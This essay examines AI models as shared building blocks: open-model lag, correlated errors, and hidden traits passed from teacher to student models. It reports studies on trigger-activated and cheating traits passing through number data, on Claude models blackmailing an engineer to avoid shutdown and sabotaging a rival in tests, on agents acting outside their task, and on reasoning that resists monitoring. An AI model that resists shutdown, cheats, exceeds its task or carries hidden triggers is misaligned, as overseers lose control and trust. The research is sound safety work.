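Customers do use the alternatives. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent open-weight models can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid growth. Fireworks, a company that runs such models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day. But existing customers may be slow to leave. Among the applications in Kim's study whose developers named a replacement for a retired model, only 8% switched to a different provider.

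### Research or customers?

Raschka's lag covers only public models, and he notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a developer uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, a service built on an open-weight model three months behind the public frontier is five months behind the developer's internal model. Some models, such as the internal one that Anthropic had no plan to release in August, may never come out.

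A developer may hold a model back because it isn't safe enough to release, because running it for millions of customers would take too many chips, or because it wants those chips for its own research. OpenAI's median researcher was already using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. Not all of this is necessarily lost revenue, since some of the chips might otherwise have been idle. But when a developer is short of chips, every experiment uses some that could have served customers.

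As AI becomes more useful for AI research, a developer has more reason to keep its compute for research and serve fewer customers, even if they would pay as much as before. Suppose a developer could earn $60 million over six months by selling some of its compute to customers. If it used that compute for research, it could release its next model a month sooner, and that model would earn $50 million a month more than the current one. Without the feedback loop, the research is worth $50 million, so the developer should sell the compute. But suppose the next model also speeds up research enough to bring the model after it forward by a month, which is worth another $50 million. The research is then worth $100 million, and the developer should keep the compute.

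Services outside the company might then face higher prices, stricter limits on use or a longer wait for the best models. In return, they would eventually get better models than they otherwise would. Developers also have good reasons not to restrict outside access too much, since they need revenue to pay for more chips and a rival can take the customers they turn away.

This competition works only while rivals have models that are nearly as good. If one developer's internal models were six months ahead, they would be about twice as capable as the models available to everyone else if capability doubled every 5.5 months, and eight times as capable if it doubled every two months. A translation company might not mind, since its customers may already be satisfied. But a company whose coding tools compete with the developer's would have to rely on a much weaker model than the developer's engineers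 use.

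## Do faults in a building block spread to everything built on it?

Many faults in a building block spread to what is built on it. Services built on the same base model tend to fail on the same inputs, and a model that writes training data for another can pass on traits that aren't visible in the text. So far, this hidden transfer seems to happen only when both models share the same base, and it can disappear when the training method changes. Sharing a block also makes repairs easier, because a developer can fix it once for every service that uses it.

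### Drexler's case for light oversight of basic research

Drexler distinguishes three roles people can have in research. They can *participate* by doing part of the work, in which case the research may have to wait for them. They can *guide* it by setting the goals and judging the results, for example by trying out a new component in an application. They can *monitor* it by watching where information and resources go and what the new components can do, and stepping in if something looks dangerous. Because only participation has to slow the loop, Drexler argues that people could stop participating and let AI systems do basic research at full speed, while still guiding and monitoring it.

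Drexler thinks this need not sacrifice safety, because the results of basic research needn't affect the outside world until somebody uses them in an application. Applications usually need much closer human guidance. He expects AI to help with that too, for instance by predicting what people would disapprove of and criticising other systems' plans.

The argument works well for a new optimizer, which has no effect until a developer trains a model with it. A translation company can then test that model before any customer uses it.

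But Drexler's argument assumes that the systems doing the research stay within their task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation acted outside theirs, which shows that AI systems can affect the outside world before anyone builds a service with them. The argument also assumes that people will find a component's faults through monitoring or tests of the finished service. This is much easier for a learning-rate rule, which is a single line of mathematics with little room for a hidden fault, than for a pretrained model, which has billions of parameters that nobody can just read and may pass every test yet behave badly on an input that nobody tried.

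### Failing on the same inputs

Suppose ten banks each wrongly reject 5% of good loan applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, almost no good applicant is rejected by all ten. If all ten use the same model in the same way, they reject the same 5%, and those applicants can't get a loan by trying another bank. The number of wrong rejections is the same in both cases.

Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

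Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even across different companies and architectures. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A customer who buys from two suppliers to be safe may therefore get two nearly identical models.

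Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If one wrong option is especially tempting, or the answer key contains a mistake, unrelated models will tend to choose the same answer and be marked wrong. This could also help explain why accurate models agree so much, since they get most of the fair questions right and more of their remaining errors fall on the flawed ones. The figures therefore probably overstate how much the models share faults of their own.

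Even so, a service can't rely on a second model to catch most of the first one's mistakes. Suppose it sends a question to a person whenever its two models disagree, and both models are wrong on the same ten questions. If they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, this check misses six of the ten, compared with about three if they agreed at the chance level of a third.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that it ranked highest for the same job. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Applying to more firms therefore helped applicants much less than it would have if the firms had ranked at random. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably a poor match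 for the job, so the 20% doesn't measure unfair rejections.

Shared mistakes cause a different problem when one model grades another, as often happens in AI research. Suppose the grader answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and marks an answer correct if it matches its own. A new model that gives all the same answers as the grader scores 100, while one that gets every question right scores 80. Kim and colleagues found that each real model they tested as a grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. A feedback loop that used such a grader to choose each new model could therefore preserve old mistakes for many generations. Graders that run a program or check a proof avoid this problem, though agents can still find loopholes in them.

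### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pass on traits through training data unrelated to them. Researchers have called this subliminal learning since 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything else and fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student never sees the instruction about cats, yet it may become more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

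The instruction seems to slightly change which numbers the teacher picks. According to earlier work that Nief and colleagues cite, the effect disappears if the student doesn't train on the tokens that it and the teacher would have predicted differently.

A liking for cats is harmless, and a simple prompt can produce it. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tried to pass on more complicated traits.

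| Trait | What the student trained on | Teacher | Student | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters correctly | 11,000 answers to unrelated requests | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
| Answers in French if the prompt includes a woman's name | 90,000 number sequences | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% with a man's name or no name |
| Tries to cheat at chess | 100,000 number sequences | nearly always | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

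The French rule is the most worrying for Drexler's argument because the trait appears only after a trigger, so the student would seem completely normal if a company's tests included no women's names. In the chess experiment, students could win only by tampering with the game. Other students, trained on numbers from teachers that hadn't been steered towards cheating, tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers didn't by itself cause the cheating.

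In the French and chess experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which contain much more information than the finished text. When the team used only the text, they needed 4.5 million number sequences to pass on the French rule, and the student followed it at most 17.0% of the time, and only 8.5% by the end of training. So a company that trains on another model's text is probably less exposed to inherited faults than a developer that trains a new model on the probabilities from its own older model.

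Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) did similar experiments with harmful behaviour in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They fine-tuned teachers to do one kind of task badly, such as giving medical advice, then used them to train students on harmless requests. Another model filtered out the teachers' harmful answers. In tests of Llama 3.1, the original model gave harmful answers 6.7% of the time, the teachers 83.3%, and students trained on the teachers' text 57.6%.

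Students reached 67.2% when they wrote all the answers themselves and the teacher only supplied the probability of each token they had chosen. A model can therefore pass on bad habits just by scoring another model's work. Removing the students' harmful answers before each update didn't prevent this. When the training data was maths problems instead of the varied requests, the rates fell to 25.6% for the teachers' text and 24.5% for scoring.

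### How far does hidden transfer reach?

These experiments mostly use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They found that it was strongest with a medium-sized set of added parameters and disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters.

The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt. The rate without the training was 8.9%.

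Nief and colleagues tested simple preferences, so their results don't rule out that a stronger trait, such as a habit of giving harmful advice, would survive full fine-tuning. But Askin's and Dubiński's teams also trained their student models with LoRA, so their results don't show that one would. Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof and don't claim to know how much the effect matters in commercial training.

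The effect also seems to require the teacher and student to share a base model. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on text from their letter-counting Qwen teacher, it counted correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for a Nemotron model trained on ordinary Qwen text. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%.

If this holds generally, hidden traits will spread furthest where many developers adapt the same base model and train on each other's outputs. Using several unrelated base models would limit the spread. Pretraining the next model from scratch may also give a developer some protection, although these experiments did not test that. Neither measure stops ordinary errors. If a model writes a false statement into a million training examples, any model that trains on them can learn it.

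### Repairing the shared block

Repairs can spread through training too. Askin and colleagues trained harmful student models with a well-behaved teacher model, which returned them close to their original behaviour. The repair worked better than the earlier transfer of harm, in which students never became as harmful as their teachers. This is probably because the original models had already received a lot of safety training, so the repair only had to restore its effects. A fault present from the start could be much harder to remove.

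*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses such a fault. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotaged a competing AI system. The team traced this mainly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chats and hardly covered situations where the model acts on its own.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in scenarios very similar to the tests lowered its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the reasons for behaving well lowered it to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

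The team got the same result with one twenty-eighth as much data by training the model to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas. The model had no tools in these conversations and wasn't in the dilemma itself, so the improvement carried over to a very different situation. This version also did better on a broader set of automated checks than the versions trained on scenarios like the tests. In separate experiments, documents about Claude's intended character and stories about AI systems behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

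A repair like this is valuable for a general building block because the developer can't foresee every service people will build on it. But the tests covered only a few kinds of misbehaviour, and Kutasov and colleagues don't think these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less optimistic seven months later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues reported the best of many methods they tried, and their most obvious method was one of the worst. So some repairs work in situations far from the training data, but a developer can't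 assume that a particular one will.

Automated research may make good repairs easier to find. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude agents looked for training methods that reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. They also still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, all ten faults already had public tests, which don't exist for a fault whose trigger is unknown.

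Even a perfect repair helps a service only after the service switches to the repaired model, and many service developers put that off until they have no choice. The maker of an open-weight model can't force anyone to switch, because people can keep running the copies they downloaded.

### Checking models before they do research

Chan and colleagues worry much more than Drexler about removing people from research. They argue that people who no longer do the work will have fewer chances to notice problems and will gradually lose the expertise to fix them. A model with harmful aims could then "poison" the development of its successors. The experiments on hidden traits make this more plausible, although researchers created those traits deliberately and no model passed them on intentionally.

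Monitoring may also be getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which gives people less to inspect. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report standard measures of how much research AI does and how fast models are improving. Companies would also report how they supervise the AI systems they use internally, which important research decisions those systems influence, and any incidents. Existing reporting rules either don't cover this internal use well or don't specify what companies must measure.

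Chan and colleagues also suggest that outside evaluators could test models before a company uses them internally, or that auditors could work inside the company, as American nuclear regulators do at power plants. For the riskiest work, governments could require isolated computers and prepare ways to pause particular research projects. They accept that these powers could delay useful progress, and that a government could abuse them to slow every company except one it favours.

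Testing models before internal use would address a weakness in Drexler's argument. If people check a model only when somebody builds a service with it, the model may already have written training data for its successor and graded it. Drexler's category of monitoring could include an earlier check, so the proposals don't require people to resume the research themselves. But each check would take time, which matters more as the loop gets faster.

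### What shared faults do to a block's value

Suppose 100 services would each lose $1 million if their building block had a serious fault. If each service has its own block, with a 5% chance of such a fault, the expected total loss is $5 million, and more than 15 services will almost never be hit together. If they all share one block with the same 5% chance, the expected loss is still $5 million, but there is a 5% chance of losing $100 million at once.

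Sharing a building block can lower the chance of a fault, because one round of testing protects all 100 services and so justifies spending much more on it. If better testing reduces that chance to 1%, the expected loss falls to $1 million. But each failure may do more damage when customers have no working alternative. If a failure costs five times as much, the expected loss returns to $5 million and sharing no longer reduces it.

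Shared faults therefore reduce the value of a general block only slightly when it writes product descriptions, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot. They matter much more when the block approves loans or checks drug doses, especially if tests are unlikely to find the fault. For those uses, a second base model with different weaknesses can be worth having even if it is slightly worse on average. Its owner will struggle to charge for the full benefit, because services that don't use it are also safer when the rest of the market doesn't fail at the same time as they do.
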